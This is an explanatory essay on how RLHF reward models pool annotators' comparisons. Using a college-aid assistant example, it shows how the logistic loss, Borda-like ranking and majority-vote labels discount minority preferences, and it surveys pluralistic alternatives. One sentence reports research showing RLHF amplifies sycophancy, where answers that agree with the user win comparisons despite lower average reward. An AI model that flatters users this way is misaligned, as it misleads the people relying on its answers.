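# How training on averaged human preferences neglects minorities, and the pluralistic alternatives

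## From many people's comparisons to one training objective

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their output. Developers show people two answers to the same request, record which one they prefer, and adjust the system to produce more answers like it. The method suits tasks where people can recognise a good answer but cannot write down a rule for one. It began with simulated robots and Atari games. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) established how to apply it to language models. OpenAI then used it for a broad range of everyday requests with InstructGPT, presented by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

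RLHF is now one of several stages in training a language model. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, last revised September 2026), Lambert distinguishes it from instruction fine-tuning, which teaches a model the question-and-answer format, and from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which works where a program can check the result, as in mathematics. RLHF mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. Disagreement between people matters most at this stage, because answers that a program can check don't require annotators' opinions.

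Developers usually handle disagreement by pooling everyone's comparisons and fitting one scoring rule to them. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys a growing body of work that analyzes this step as a collective decision, much like an election, to identify who loses by it. Pluralistic alignment means training that treats disagreement as part of the target instead of as noise. The arguments depend on details of the training pipeline, so it helps to follow a single comparison through it.

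### One comparison, from annotator to model

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical company that runs an AI assistant for high-school students applying to college. The company asks its customers which answers they find helpful. Some answers describe the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose a student asks for help and chooses between answer A, which covers essays and deadlines, and answer B, which explains the grant.

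How likely is she to pick A? The standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model. Write u(A) and u(B) for the utility she gets from each answer, and call the difference d = u(A) − u(B) her margin. Then

P(she picks A) = σ(β·d), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. The choice sharpness β sets how strongly margins affect choices. When β is near zero, people pick almost at random, and when it is high, they almost always pick the answer they prefer, even if they prefer it only slightly. With β = 1, a student picks A 50% of the time if her margin is 0, 73% if it is 1, and 95% if it is 3.

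Her choice then joins a pool. In the standard set-up the record holds the request (the prompt), the chosen answer and the rejected one. Her identity, her family's income and the strength of her preference are all absent; Siththaranjan and colleagues call missing facts of this kind hidden context. What survives is the overall rate at which A beats B. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, write that rate as a sum of the groups' own rates, weighted by their shares. For a majority and a minority with share w:

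P(A beats B) = (1 − w)·P(majority member picks A) + w·P(minority member picks A).

If 80% of customers come from high-income families and always pick A, and the other 20% always pick B, A wins 80% of the pooled comparisons.

Next the developers fit a reward model, a function r(x, y) that gives each answer y to a prompt x one number. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a score in place of text. They choose its parameters to minimise the logistic loss:

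L(r) = average over the pool of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

Each comparison adds a penalty, and the average penalty is the expected loss. The penalty is 0.13 when the chosen answer scores 2 points above the rejected one and 2.13 when it scores 2 points below. For a single pair of answers, if a share p of the pool chose A, the loss is lowest when A's score is log(p/(1 − p)) above the other answer's. In the 80–20 pool, A therefore leads by log 4, about 1.39. With many answers, the gaps can't all be set independently, and under ideal conditions the fitted scores rank answers in the same order as the Borda count, an old voting rule.

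Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's reward model on about 33,000 prompts. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine answers, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons.

The last step trains the language model itself against the score. In this setting researchers call the model a policy, meaning a probability distribution π over answers to each prompt. Training looks for the policy that maximises

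E[r(x, y)] − λ·KL(π ‖ π₀).

The expectation E is taken over prompts and the policy's own answers, and π₀ is the model before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π₀) over the policy's answers and measures how far the policy has moved from π₀. The penalty λ sets how much that movement lowers the objective. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers resembling those it was fitted on, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

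This objective has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x)·exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. Move the reward inside the logarithm, and for each prompt the objective becomes −λ times the KL divergence between the policy and the distribution on the right-hand side, plus the constant λ·log Z(x). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions coincide, so no other policy does better. Real training only approximates this solution, but the formula shows what the score does. Each answer keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

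Rafailov and colleagues also showed that developers can skip the separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), rearranges the solution to express the reward in terms of the policy: r = λ·log(π/π₀) + λ·log Z(x). The term Z(x) cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The remaining difference goes into the logistic loss, so a single round of training replaces two. This saves much engineering work but does not change how disagreement is treated. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) find DPO equivalent to RLHF in their analysis of populations with mixed preferences.

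The notation in the papers can confuse readers, mostly because much of the literature uses β for the KL penalty.

| Symbol | Meaning | Usage in the papers |
|---|---|---|
| w | a group's share of the population or of the feedback | η(u) in Chakraborty and colleagues; in Rafailov and colleagues a subscript w marks the winning answer |
| d | margin: how much more utility a person gets from one answer than from another | in Gölz and colleagues, d is the number of comparisons per person |
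| β | choice sharpness, equal to 1 unless stated | the same in Gölz and colleagues |
| λ | KL penalty; a smaller value means stronger optimisation | β in Lambert, Rafailov and colleagues, Ouyang and colleagues and Chakraborty and colleagues; 1/β in Halpern and colleagues; in Siththaranjan and colleagues, λ is an unrelated term that keeps the learned scores small |

### Why one score treats disagreement as noise

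A single score per answer makes sense if everyone is judging the same thing. Gölz and colleagues point out that the designers of RLHF had one user in mind, perhaps a representative one, whose choices vary around stable preferences. Given enough comparisons, the fitted scores recover that user's utilities up to a constant. When the same model is fitted to many people's choices, it produces the preferences of what they call a "mythical" user, who would best explain the pooled choices but may not resemble anyone in the group.

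The 80–20 pool could come from students who all prefer A by the same margin of 1.39 and pick B one time in five through haste or mood. It could also come from a large group that always picks A and a small group that always picks B. Both cases produce the same pool, and so the same reward model and policy. An assistant that always gives A suits everybody in the first case, but in the second it gives a fifth of its users the wrong answer every time. Standard reward modelling assumes the first case. Halpern and colleagues describe it as treating annotators as interchangeable and their conflicting choices as noisy observations of a common truth.

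On some tasks, there is decent evidence that disagreement between labelers is noise. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* reports significant disagreement even between labelers who understood the task in a similar way and were trying to be consistent, which looks a lot like noise. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labelers agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons. Taking the most common of three labels for the same pair raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, and on about 95% of those they had talked over. This is consistent with error, which shrinks with averaging and discussion. But people can check a summary against its source text, and they have nothing comparable for advice about college.

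Ouyang and colleagues tested whether their scores carried over to new people across a wider range of requests. They split their labelers into five groups, fitted reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the held-out group, compared with 72.4% on the labelers used for fitting. This small drop is evidence of a shared standard among those contractors, but it is little evidence about people unlike them. An average agreement rate (about 73% for InstructGPT's labelers) also can't show whether people share one wavering preference or belong to two groups with firm, opposing preferences. In the 80–20 example, two randomly drawn students agree 68% of the time in either case.

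### Being few and caring a lot

A minority here is a group whose preferences differ from the majority's and whose share w of the population or of the feedback is small. The margin d separately measures how much its members care. A small group that is close to indifferent loses little when the majority gets its way, but other small groups have a great deal at stake. The low-income students in the Pell Grant case are both few and strongly affected. According to Siththaranjan and colleagues, dropping the Pell Grant information makes the assistant marginally better for most users and drastically worse for students who rely on it to see how they can afford college. In other cases, the majority cares a lot and the minority barely minds.

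Weighing one person's margin against another's requires a common scale. Gölz and colleagues get one by assuming that every person's utilities lie between 0 and 1. This assumption is substantive because comparisons alone do not provide a common scale.

A trained system neglects a minority when it serves them much worse than an available alternative would, because of the way its developers combined preferences. Not every minority that loses out is neglected. When people want incompatible things and the model can give only one answer, somebody goes without, and Ouyang and colleagues concede that nobody can train a system that suits everyone's preferences at once. The Pell Grant case counts as neglect because some alternatives would barely inconvenience the majority. The assistant could mention the grant in two lines at the end, or ask about the student's circumstances first. Neglect is much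 harder to establish where every alternative would be much worse for the majority.

### Three places where a minority can lose

InstructGPT's feedback came from about 40 contractors, mostly English-speaking people in the United States or Southeast Asia. OpenAI chose them using a screening test that measured, among other things, how often they agreed with its researchers. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the researchers also influenced the feedback by writing the labeling instructions, and that customers did so by supplying most of the prompts. For much of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waitlist that had started with its own employees. Such selection can reduce a group's share of the feedback far below its share of the users, or to zero. The company in the college example has the same problem, since its paying customers are richer than students in general.

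**How the answers are combined.** Even a perfectly representative sample would not remove this difficulty. If low-income students are 20% of users and 20% of annotators, the pooled rate still mostly reflects what the other 80% chose, and one score per answer cannot record that two groups want different things. For InstructGPT, only one contractor labeled most comparisons, to limit costs, so disagreement was often invisible. Ouyang and colleagues doubted that the average labeler's preference was always the right target. They suggested that developers might want to give more weight to labelers from a minority group when a text disproportionately affects that group.

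The effect of the majority's lead depends on how strongly the model is optimised. Suppose the starting model gives answers A and B equally often, and the 80–20 pool gives A a reward lead of log 4. With λ = 1, the exact solution produces A four times as often as B, so a fifth of the answers still mention the grant. Lowering λ strengthens the optimisation. At λ = 0.5 the ratio is sixteen to one, and at λ = 0.1 it is about a million to one, so the assistant practically never mentions the grant. The annotators and the reward model are the same in all three cases. Halpern and colleagues warn that when optimisation is strong, even a small gap between two scores can shift a large amount of probability, so an aggregation error that looked minor in the reward model can become a large one in the trained system.

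## How minimising average loss discounts a minority, and what Jensen's inequality adds

That error begins in the loss function, before any optimisation of the language model. An expected loss is an average over people, so it splits into one term for each group. If a minority supplies a share w of the feedback, the expected loss of an answer a is

L(a) = (1 − w)·L_majority(a) + w·L_minority(a).

The average counts each person equally, so minority members lose influence only because they are few. With w = 0.2, a change that lowers every majority member's loss by 1 lowers the average loss as long as it raises every minority member's loss by less than 4. With w = 0.05, the limit is 19. These limits hold for any loss function. The function's shape determines how much each group's loss changes as the answer moves, and therefore where the average is lowest.

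### The answer with the lowest average loss

Suppose the company with the college assistant has to choose a, the number of sentences about financial aid in the standard answer every student gets. 80% of students want 0 and 20% want 10.

Under squared loss, the penalty for a student who wants t sentences is (a − t)². The average penalty is 0.8·a² + 0.2·(a − 10)². Its slope is 2a − 4, which is zero at a = 2. For any population, the slope is twice the difference between a and the mean of t, so the average penalty is lowest when a equals that mean.

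Absolute loss is the distance between a and t. Between 0 and 10, each extra sentence adds one unit of loss for 80% of students and removes one unit for the other 20%, so the average loss rises by 0.6 per sentence and the best answer is 0. Because only the number of people on each side of a matters, the average loss is lowest at the median, where half the people are on either side.

Zero-one loss is 0 when an answer exactly matches what a student wants and 1 otherwise. If 80% of students want an answer with no sentences and 20% want one with ten, the average loss is 0.2 for no sentences, 0.8 for ten, and 1 for any compromise. The average is lowest at the most common preference, which with two groups is the majority's.

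Reward models are trained with logistic loss, which measures how poorly a predicted probability fits the choice someone made. The slope of the average loss with respect to A's lead in score is the predicted probability of A minus the pooled rate at which people chose A. That slope is zero when the two are equal, so the average loss is lowest when the model predicts the pooled rate.

| Loss | Penalty | Lowest average at | In the example |
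|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | squared distance from the person's wish | the mean | 2 sentences |
| Absolute | distance from the person's wish | the median | 0 sentences |
| Zero-one | 0 for an exact match, otherwise 1 | the most common wish | 0 sentences |
| Logistic | −log of the probability given to the person's choice | the pooled choice probability | probability 0.8 of choosing 0 over 10 |

The losses also differ in how they treat a minority with extreme wishes. If the 20% wanted 100 sentences instead of 10, the mean would move from 2 to 20, while the median and the most common wish would stay at 0. Squared loss therefore gives people more influence the further their wishes are from everyone else's, and this effect can be large. If 1% of students wanted 1,000 sentences and the rest wanted none, the mean would be 10. Under absolute and zero-one loss, the result of a two-way split is whatever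 the majority wants, however much the minority wants.

Developers often apply something close to zero-one loss before they train the reward model. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments reduce several annotators' labels to a majority vote and discard the split as noise. If three randomly chosen annotators from the 80–20 pool label each pair, and each group always picks its own answer, the minority's answer wins only when at least two of the three come from the minority, which happens 10.4% of the time. The minority's share of the labels falls from 20% to about 10%, and A's fitted lead rises from 1.39 to 2.15. With nine annotators per pair, the minority's answer would win about 2% of the time, so collecting more opinions on each pair shrinks the minority's share further if developers keep only the winner.

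### Who bears the loss that remains

If the standard answer has two sentences, the squared loss is 4 for each majority student and 64 for each minority student. The average is 0.8·4 + 0.2·64 = 16.

The split follows a simple rule. Place the majority's wish at 0 and the minority's at a distance D. The mean is wD, so

- the majority contributes (1 − w)·(wD)² = w(1 − w)D²·w to the average;
- the minority contributes w·((1 − w)D)² = w(1 − w)D²·(1 − w).

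The two contributions add up to w(1 − w)D², and the minority's share of that total is 1 − w. A group that makes up 20% of the population therefore accounts for 80% of the loss, and a group that makes up 5% accounts for 95%. Each minority member's loss is ((1 − w)/w)² times a majority member's, which is 16 times in the example, where w = 0.2, and 361 times when w = 0.05. This ratio doesn't depend on D, so it is due to the minority's size and not to how far its preferences are from the majority's.

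An unequal split of the loss doesn't by itself prove neglect. Five sentences would give every student the same loss, 25, but would raise the average from 16. People can reasonably disagree about whether that is better. Much of the loss comes from giving everyone the same answer, and an assistant that first asked about a student's circumstances could avoid most of it.

The factor 1 − w also appears in reward models. With two groups, the distance between the pooled choice probability and the minority's own is exactly 1 − w times the distance between the groups. Chakraborty and colleagues prove more generally that the parameters of the single reward model differ from those of a model fitted to one group alone by at least a constant times ε(1 − w), where ε measures how distinctive the group's choices are. For a group that is already small, distinctiveness affects this bound more than size does,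 because shrinking the group from 20% to 2% raises 1 − w only from 0.80 to 0.98.

A minority can be neglected even when its preferences are compatible with the majority's. In a small experiment with film reviews, Chakraborty and colleagues set up a majority that wanted positive reviews and hardly cared about length, and a minority that wanted short reviews and hardly cared about tone. A short, positive review would have pleased both groups. The model trained on a single reward wrote very positive reviews but didn't keep them short.

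Dilution accounts for at least part of this. Suppose the minority is 20%, and each group picks the review with its favoured quality 90% of the time and chooses at random on the other quality. A model fitted to either group alone would give that group's favoured quality a lead of 2.20. In the pooled data, the positive review wins 82% of comparisons, for a lead of 1.52, and the short review wins 58%, for a lead of 0.32. Even though the majority is indifferent to brevity, the minority's preference keeps only 15% of its strength, compared with 69% for the majority's.

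### What the average person conceals

Discussions of averaged preferences often use Jensen's inequality for two different purposes. The inequality states that for a convex function f, one whose graph curves upwards, the average of f(x) is at least f of the average x. For a concave function, the inequality is reversed. The difference between the two sides is the Jensen gap.

Jensen's inequality applies first to the loss. In the example, the average student wants two sentences, and a student who actually wanted two would have a loss of 0, but the average loss across students is 16. A company that tested its assistant on a composite student, built by averaging everyone's wishes, would record a loss of 0 while a fifth of its users had a loss of 64.

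For squared loss the gap has an exact form. For any answer a,

average of (a − t)² = (a − average t)² + variance of t.

The variance here is 0.8·0.2·10² = 16, which is the whole gap.

The identity shows that the Jensen gap doesn't cause the neglect under squared loss. The gap is the variance, which doesn't depend on a, so minimising the average loss and minimising the loss of the average student give the same answer, two sentences. Ignoring the gap changes the reported loss without changing the choice of a.

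The Jensen gap also doesn't show who bears the loss. Imagine that half the students wanted 6 sentences and the other half wanted −2 (impossible for sentences, but possible for a quantity such as a temperature setting). The mean would still be 2 and the variance still 16, but every person would have a loss of 16. The two populations have the same average person, average loss and Jensen gap, but only the original one contains a group that loses far more than the rest.

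Absolute loss separates the ideas more clearly. The best answer is then 0 sentences, with an average loss of 0.2·10 = 2. A student who wanted the average, 2 sentences, would also have a loss of 2, so the Jensen gap is zero even though the minority bears all of the loss. A developer who cares how losses are spread across students has to build that into the objective, for instance with a concave welfare function, which gives more weight to gains for people who are worse off.

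### Why strong preferences fade in comparison data

The second use of Jensen's inequality concerns the logistic function that turns margins into choices, where averaging can change the decision. Suppose 80% of students prefer answer A, about essays and deadlines, by 1, and 20% prefer answer B, about the Pell Grant, by 5. The margin d is then 1 for the majority and −5 for the minority.

The average margin is 0.8·1 + 0.2·(−5) = −0.2, so mean utility favours B by 0.2. Now let the students choose, with β = 1. A majority student picks A with probability σ(1) = 0.731, and a minority student does so with probability σ(−5) = 0.007. The pooled probability is

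0.8·0.731 + 0.2·0.007 = 0.586.

The reward model fitted to this pool scores A higher than B by log(0.586/0.414), or 0.35. If everyone had shared the average margin of −0.2, A would have won only 45% of comparisons and the model would have scored B higher. Unlimited data wouldn't help, because 0.586 is the exact rate in the whole population, and anonymous comparisons alone can't in general recover the mean utility.

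The minority loses because the probability of choosing B can't exceed 100%, no matter how strongly someone prefers it. Students who prefer B by 5 already pick it 99.3% of the time. If their margin grew to 50, they would pick it almost every time, but the pooled probability of choosing A would fall only from 0.586 to 0.585. A's fitted lead would barely change, even though the average margin would go from −0.2 to −9.2. In this example, no minority margin is large enough to overturn A's lead.

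A minority can change the pooled result only when the majority is nearly indifferent. When the majority's margin falls below about 0.51, its members pick B often enough by chance that a determined 20% can give B most of the pooled choices. The result therefore depends less on how strongly the minority prefers B than on how close the majority is to indifference.

The Pell Grant story has the same structure, although Siththaranjan and colleagues give no margins for it. In their account, mean utility again favours mentioning the grant. Their formal model assumes that every student always picks the answer she prefers, so her choice reveals nothing about her margin, and A has the lead of 1.39 from the 80–20 pool.

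Regression on utilities would give a different result. If the company could observe how much each student values each answer and fitted those values with squared loss, the scores would converge to the means and B would lead by 0.2. The students and their shares would be the same, so the difference comes from what the company records and which loss it minimises. However, this method would need students' ratings to be honest and on a common scale, which is a demanding requirement.

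How much of the minority's intensity survives depends on the choice sharpness β. The margins in the table are 1 and −5 throughout.

| β | Majority member picks A | Minority member picks A | Pooled | A's fitted lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.378 | 0.495 | −0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.076 | 0.513 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.007 | 0.586 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.000 | 0.795 | 1.35 |

When choices are very noisy, the logistic function is almost a straight line over the relevant margins, so the average choice probability depends almost entirely on the mean difference in utility. B, which has the higher mean utility, then comes out slightly ahead. Above a sharpness of about 0.37, the result flips. As people choose more consistently, each choice becomes more like a vote, and the data contain less information about how strongly anyone cares. Developers don't usually allow for differences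 in sharpness. *MixDPO* (2026) points out that alignment methods typically fix one β for all training examples, which assumes that every annotation is equally decisive.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives a second example, with a smaller minority and a much stronger objection. In it, 90% of people prefer one answer by 0.5, while the remaining 10% find that answer offensive and prefer the alternative by 10.5. Mean utility favours the alternative by 0.6, but the majority's answer still wins 56% of comparisons and gets a fitted lead of 0.24. The error is larger than in the Pell Grant example, yet a developer looking at the pooled comparisons would see close to a tie.

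The same arithmetic applies when the average is taken over answers instead of people. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that answers that agree with the user can win almost every comparison with answers that don't, yet have a lower average reward. This requires a few agreeing answers with very low rewards, which pull down the average even though each answer can lose only the comparisons in which it appears.

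### Which way the distortion runs

The logistic function is convex below zero and concave above it, so the direction of Jensen's inequality depends on which side of zero the margins fall. Suppose everyone prefers A, 80% by a margin of 1 and 20% by a margin of 5. Both margins are in the concave region, so the average choice probability is lower than the probability at the average margin. The fitted lead is therefore 1.29, below the mean margin of 1.8. If everyone preferred B by these margins instead, the pooled fit would understate B's lead by the same amount. The ranking is right in both cases, but the people with the strongest preferences count for less than their margins warrant.

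When margins fall on both sides of zero, as they do whenever people truly disagree, the inequality alone doesn't settle the direction. Shirali and colleagues use an approximation that helps. Write d̄ for the average margin. Then

average of σ(d) ≈ σ(d̄) + ½·σ″(d̄)·variance of d,

where σ″, the second derivative, measures curvature. It is positive when d̄ is below zero and negative when d̄ is above zero. The correction therefore tends to push the pooled probability towards one half, and sometimes past it. Standard DPO in effect drops the second term.

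In the A-or-B example, σ(d̄) is 0.450 and the variance of the margins is 5.76. The correction raises the estimate to 0.521, which is already on the wrong side of one half, while the true pooled probability is 0.586. The approximation therefore gets the direction right and accounts for about half of the gap between σ(d̄) and the pooled probability. It is less reliable when a few people have very large margins, which is the case of most interest here.

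The distortion can also favour a minority. If the intensities are swapped, so that 80% prefer A by 5 and 20% prefer B by 1, the mean margin is 3.8 in A's favour, but the fitted lead is only 1.72. The logistic function compresses strong preferences whichever group holds them. Here the majority holds them, so the minority gets more weight, relative to the majority, than mean utility would give it.

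Still, the ranking's errors are asymmetric. Suppose every member of the majority prefers A by a margin m, and every member of the minority prefers B by a margin n. If mean utility favours A, the pooled comparisons favour A too, so the ranking can be wrong only when mean utility favours B. This is because each person's effect on the pooled result depends on how far her choice probability is from one half, and that distance grows less than proportionally with her margin.

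If n is no larger than m, the majority is larger and has at least as much push per person, so A wins. If n is larger than m, the minority's push per person is at most n/m times the majority's. When mean utility favours A, n/m is smaller than the majority's numerical advantage, (1 − w)/w, so A wins again. The only possible reversal is therefore that the pool favours the majority's answer when mean utility favours the minority's. Real populations are more complicated than two uniform groups, but this is a decent reason to associate the distortion with minorities in particular.

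Reversals also require a lopsided population. If margins spread symmetrically around their average, the fitted lead is too small but has the right sign. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a related result for whole sets of answers. Under mild conditions, preference learning ranks answers by mean utility if the hidden differences between people scatter utilities around the mean independently and in the same way for every answer. The Pell Grant breaks that condition because it matters enormously to some students and hardly at all to others, while the value of advice on essays and deadlines varies much less between students.

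Changing each group's share of the annotators can undo the effect of the logistic curve. If the company recruited enough low-income students to make up 32% of its annotators instead of 20%, with the margins and the logistic function unchanged, the pooled probability in the A-or-B example would fall just below one half and B would take the lead. But someone would have to know in advance which group has more at stake, because the comparisons don't show it.

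### Whether the discount is a fault, and how large it is

Giving less weight to strong preferences is sometimes good. Siththaranjan and colleagues consider it a failure in the Pell Grant case, but also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. The 1% who wanted 1,000 sentences are a mild example, and a worse one would be a small group that gets intense satisfaction from seeing others insulted. Under mean utility, such a group can outweigh everybody else if its preferences are strong enough, whereas in pooled comparisons its influence can't exceed its share. Anyone who objects to the logistic discount needs some other way to limit fanatics, or an argument that their utilities deserve full weight.

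The size of the distortion varies a lot too. Shirali and colleagues relabelled a public set of chatbot comparisons with three types of simulated user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A reward model trained in the standard way on the anonymous mixture ranked 89.6% of test pairs in the same order as the true average reward. A method that used labels from all three types reached 93.9%. Pooling therefore accounted for some but not all of the errors, in a population that the researchers had designed to disagree.

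The effect is smaller still in real choices. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) aim to estimate the average margin. They compare the pooled Bradley–Terry estimate with one that also uses how long people took to decide. On simulated data, the pooled estimate's error levelled off above zero as the sample grew.

They then used 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. They averaged separate estimates for each participant and checked how closely the pooled estimate pointed in the same direction as that average, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The pooled estimate scored about 0.993 to 0.994, compared with about 0.998 for the estimate with response times, so pooling did little damage there. But the test had only two features, the size of the reward and the delay, and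 it ignored the overall strength of preferences, so it is weak evidence about cases like the Pell Grant, where a few people care far more than the rest.

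## The voting rule that reward learning applies, and what optimisation does to its result

When a prompt has only two possible answers, a reward model gives the higher score to the one that wins more of the pooled comparisons. Most prompts have many possible answers, and each answer's score then depends on how it does against all the others. Under ideal conditions, the fitted scores rank answers in the same order as a voting rule called the Borda count.

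### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Fix a prompt, and write P(y beats z) for the pooled rate at which people choose answer y over answer z. The Borda score of y is its average win rate against an alternative z, drawn at random from the answers that developers use for comparisons:

Borda(y) = average over z of P(y beats z).

For a single pair, the logistic loss is lowest when the predicted choice probability equals the pooled rate. With many answers, the loss is lowest when the two are equal on average across each answer's opponents:

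average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y beats z) = Borda(y).

This is the condition that the slope of the loss with respect to r(y) is zero. If f(t) is the average over z of σ(t − r(z)), the condition becomes f(r(y)) = Borda(y). Since f is the same for every answer and always increases, an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher r.

The proof does not require people to choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, so it holds however they disagree. Halpern and colleagues trace its central identity to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, and Siththaranjan and colleagues restated the result for RLHF.

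The Borda result idealises training by assuming that developers know every pooled rate exactly, as if they had unlimited comparisons, and that they draw both answers in a pair independently from the same distribution. It also assumes that each answer's score can change without affecting any other. Real answers resemble one another, but *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) observes that most research linking alignment to voting theory also treats alternatives as unstructured. Finally, the result requires the best-fitting scores to be finite. If one answer won every comparison, its score would rise without limit, but Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the ranking still follows Borda when a small penalty keeps the scores bounded.

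Their example with three answers, labelled here as bold, safe and plain, shows how the rule behaves. The bold answer has a value of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the other 40%. The safe answer has a value of 1 for a tenth of people, all from that 40%, and 3 for everyone else. The plain answer has a value of 2 for everyone.

| Answer | Mean utility | Beats bold | Beats safe | Beats plain | Borda score |
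|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 6.0 | tie | 60% | 60% | 0.57 |
| Safe | 2.8 | 40% | tie | 90% | 0.60 |
| Plain | 2.0 | 40% | 10% | tie | 0.33 |

The bold answer has the highest mean utility and beats both other answers head to head, yet the reward model ranks the safe answer first because it does so well against the plain one. This protects a minority, because the 40% who get nothing from the bold answer get at least 1 from the safe one. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptability over strong support, and note the classic complaint that it rewards blandness. A minority can gain from Borda when its members object to the majority's favourite and a tolerable compromise exists, but it loses when it needs something most other people rank low, such as information about the Pell Grant.

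The ranking also depends on which answers are in the pool. If the developers dropped the plain answer, the bold one would win by 60 to 40, although nobody's opinions had changed. This matters for language models because they produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Procaccia and others that adding near-copies can change the learned rewards. Giving less weight to answers that have many similar ones in the pool fixes the problem, but somebody has to define which answers count as similar.

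Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that the rule also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. In the three-answer example, if the 60% who love the bold answer pretended to prefer the plain answer to the safe one, the safe answer's Borda score would fall from 0.60 to 0.40 and the bold answer would come first.

### Percentiles in place of stakes

Suppose that people always pick the answer they prefer and that developers draw alternatives evenly from a fixed list. The Borda score of y is an average over people and over alternatives, and the order of averaging doesn't matter. Averaging over alternatives first gives, for each person, the share of the list that she ranks below y, with ties counting as half. That share is y's percentile in her own ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this to put the two ways of averaging side by side:

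- Borda(y) = average over people of y's percentile for that person;
- mean utility(y) = average over people of y's utility for that person.

A percentile can't exceed 100%, however much is at stake. Suppose the college assistant can give ten answers. Nine are versions of the advice on essays and deadlines, each worth between 1.01 and 1.09 to a high-income student and nothing to a low-income student who can't see how to pay for college. The tenth explains the Pell Grant and is worth 1 to the high-income student and 5 to the low-income one. If 80% of students are high-income and 20% are low-income, the grant answer has a mean utility of 1.8, about twice the 0.87 of the best essay answer.

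The Borda count ranks the grant answer ninth out of ten. The majority ranks it last, at the 5th percentile, and the minority ranks it first, at the 95th, so its score is 0.8·0.05 + 0.2·0.95 = 0.23. The best essay answer scores 0.85. The grant answer would still score 0.23 if the grant were worth 500 to a low-income student instead of 5. Percentiles also inflate small differences. A high-income student's favourite and least favourite answers differ by 0.09 in utility but by 90 percentile points, because many nearly equal answers lie between them.

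Strong preferences are compressed even when choices aren't noisy. If a person's utilities across the list are roughly bell-shaped, the percentile she gives an alternative is an S-shaped function of its utility, much like the logistic curve. When choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, each person contributes the average of σ(β(u(y) − u(z))) over the alternatives z. This average is a smoothed percentile that approaches the exact one as the choice sharpness β grows.

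Developers who want to replace the Borda count have limited options if they keep comparisons anonymous. Many voting rules award points according to an answer's position in each person's ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda is the only one of these whose result can be computed from pooled pairwise rates. Counting first places, for example, requires people's whole rankings. Pooled rates are enough, however, for rules that depend only on which answer wins each pair.

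### What majority-vote labels do to the rule

One such rule already in use is the Copeland rule, which scores an answer by how many of its rivals it beats in majority contests. When developers replace the annotators' split on each pair with the majority's verdict, a 60% win rate becomes 100% and a 40% win rate becomes zero. Halpern and colleagues point out that the Borda count of these new rates is the Copeland score.

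In the three-answer example, this moves the bold answer into first place, because it wins two contests while the safe answer wins one and the plain answer none. As a result, 40% of people get nothing. The safe answer was attractive because 90% of people preferred it to the plain answer, while only 60% preferred the bold answer to the plain one, but majority labels record both results as wins.

The change is only partial when few annotators label each pair. If three randomly chosen people label each pair and the majority decides, the safe answer still leads narrowly, by 0.608 to 0.599. With five, the bold answer leads by 0.622 to 0.603. A developer who hired the extra annotators only to improve data quality would also change the voting rule.

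### When answers can't have independent scores

A real reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared, so it computes every score from shared parameters, and changing one answer's score changes others. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest case, where the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's known features. They prove that this restriction can make the fitted reward rank one answer above another even when every person prefers the second. The result holds for logistic loss and a wide family of other convex losses.

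An example with the features from their proof shows how this can happen. Each answer has a length and a clarity, written as a pair. A long answer is (2, 1), a medium one is (1, 1) and a short one is (0, 0). Everyone values a unit of clarity at 1. A majority of 80% also values a unit of length at 1, while the other 20% value it at −2. The majority then ranks the answers long, medium, short, and the minority ranks them in reverse.

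All three pairs split 80–20, so the logistic loss is lowest when the three scores are evenly spaced. Length alone spaces them evenly, so the best fit puts a weight of about 0.97 on length and exactly 0 on clarity, the one quality everybody wants. If one of two further answers is slightly clearer than the other and shorter by a tenth of that amount, everyone prefers it, but the model scores it lower because only length affects the score.

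The failure can persist even when the training data includes the pair of answers on which everyone agrees. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the proof uses two answers whose difference is vanishingly small. Comparing them hardly affects the shared weights, so larger differences elsewhere in the data determine the fit.

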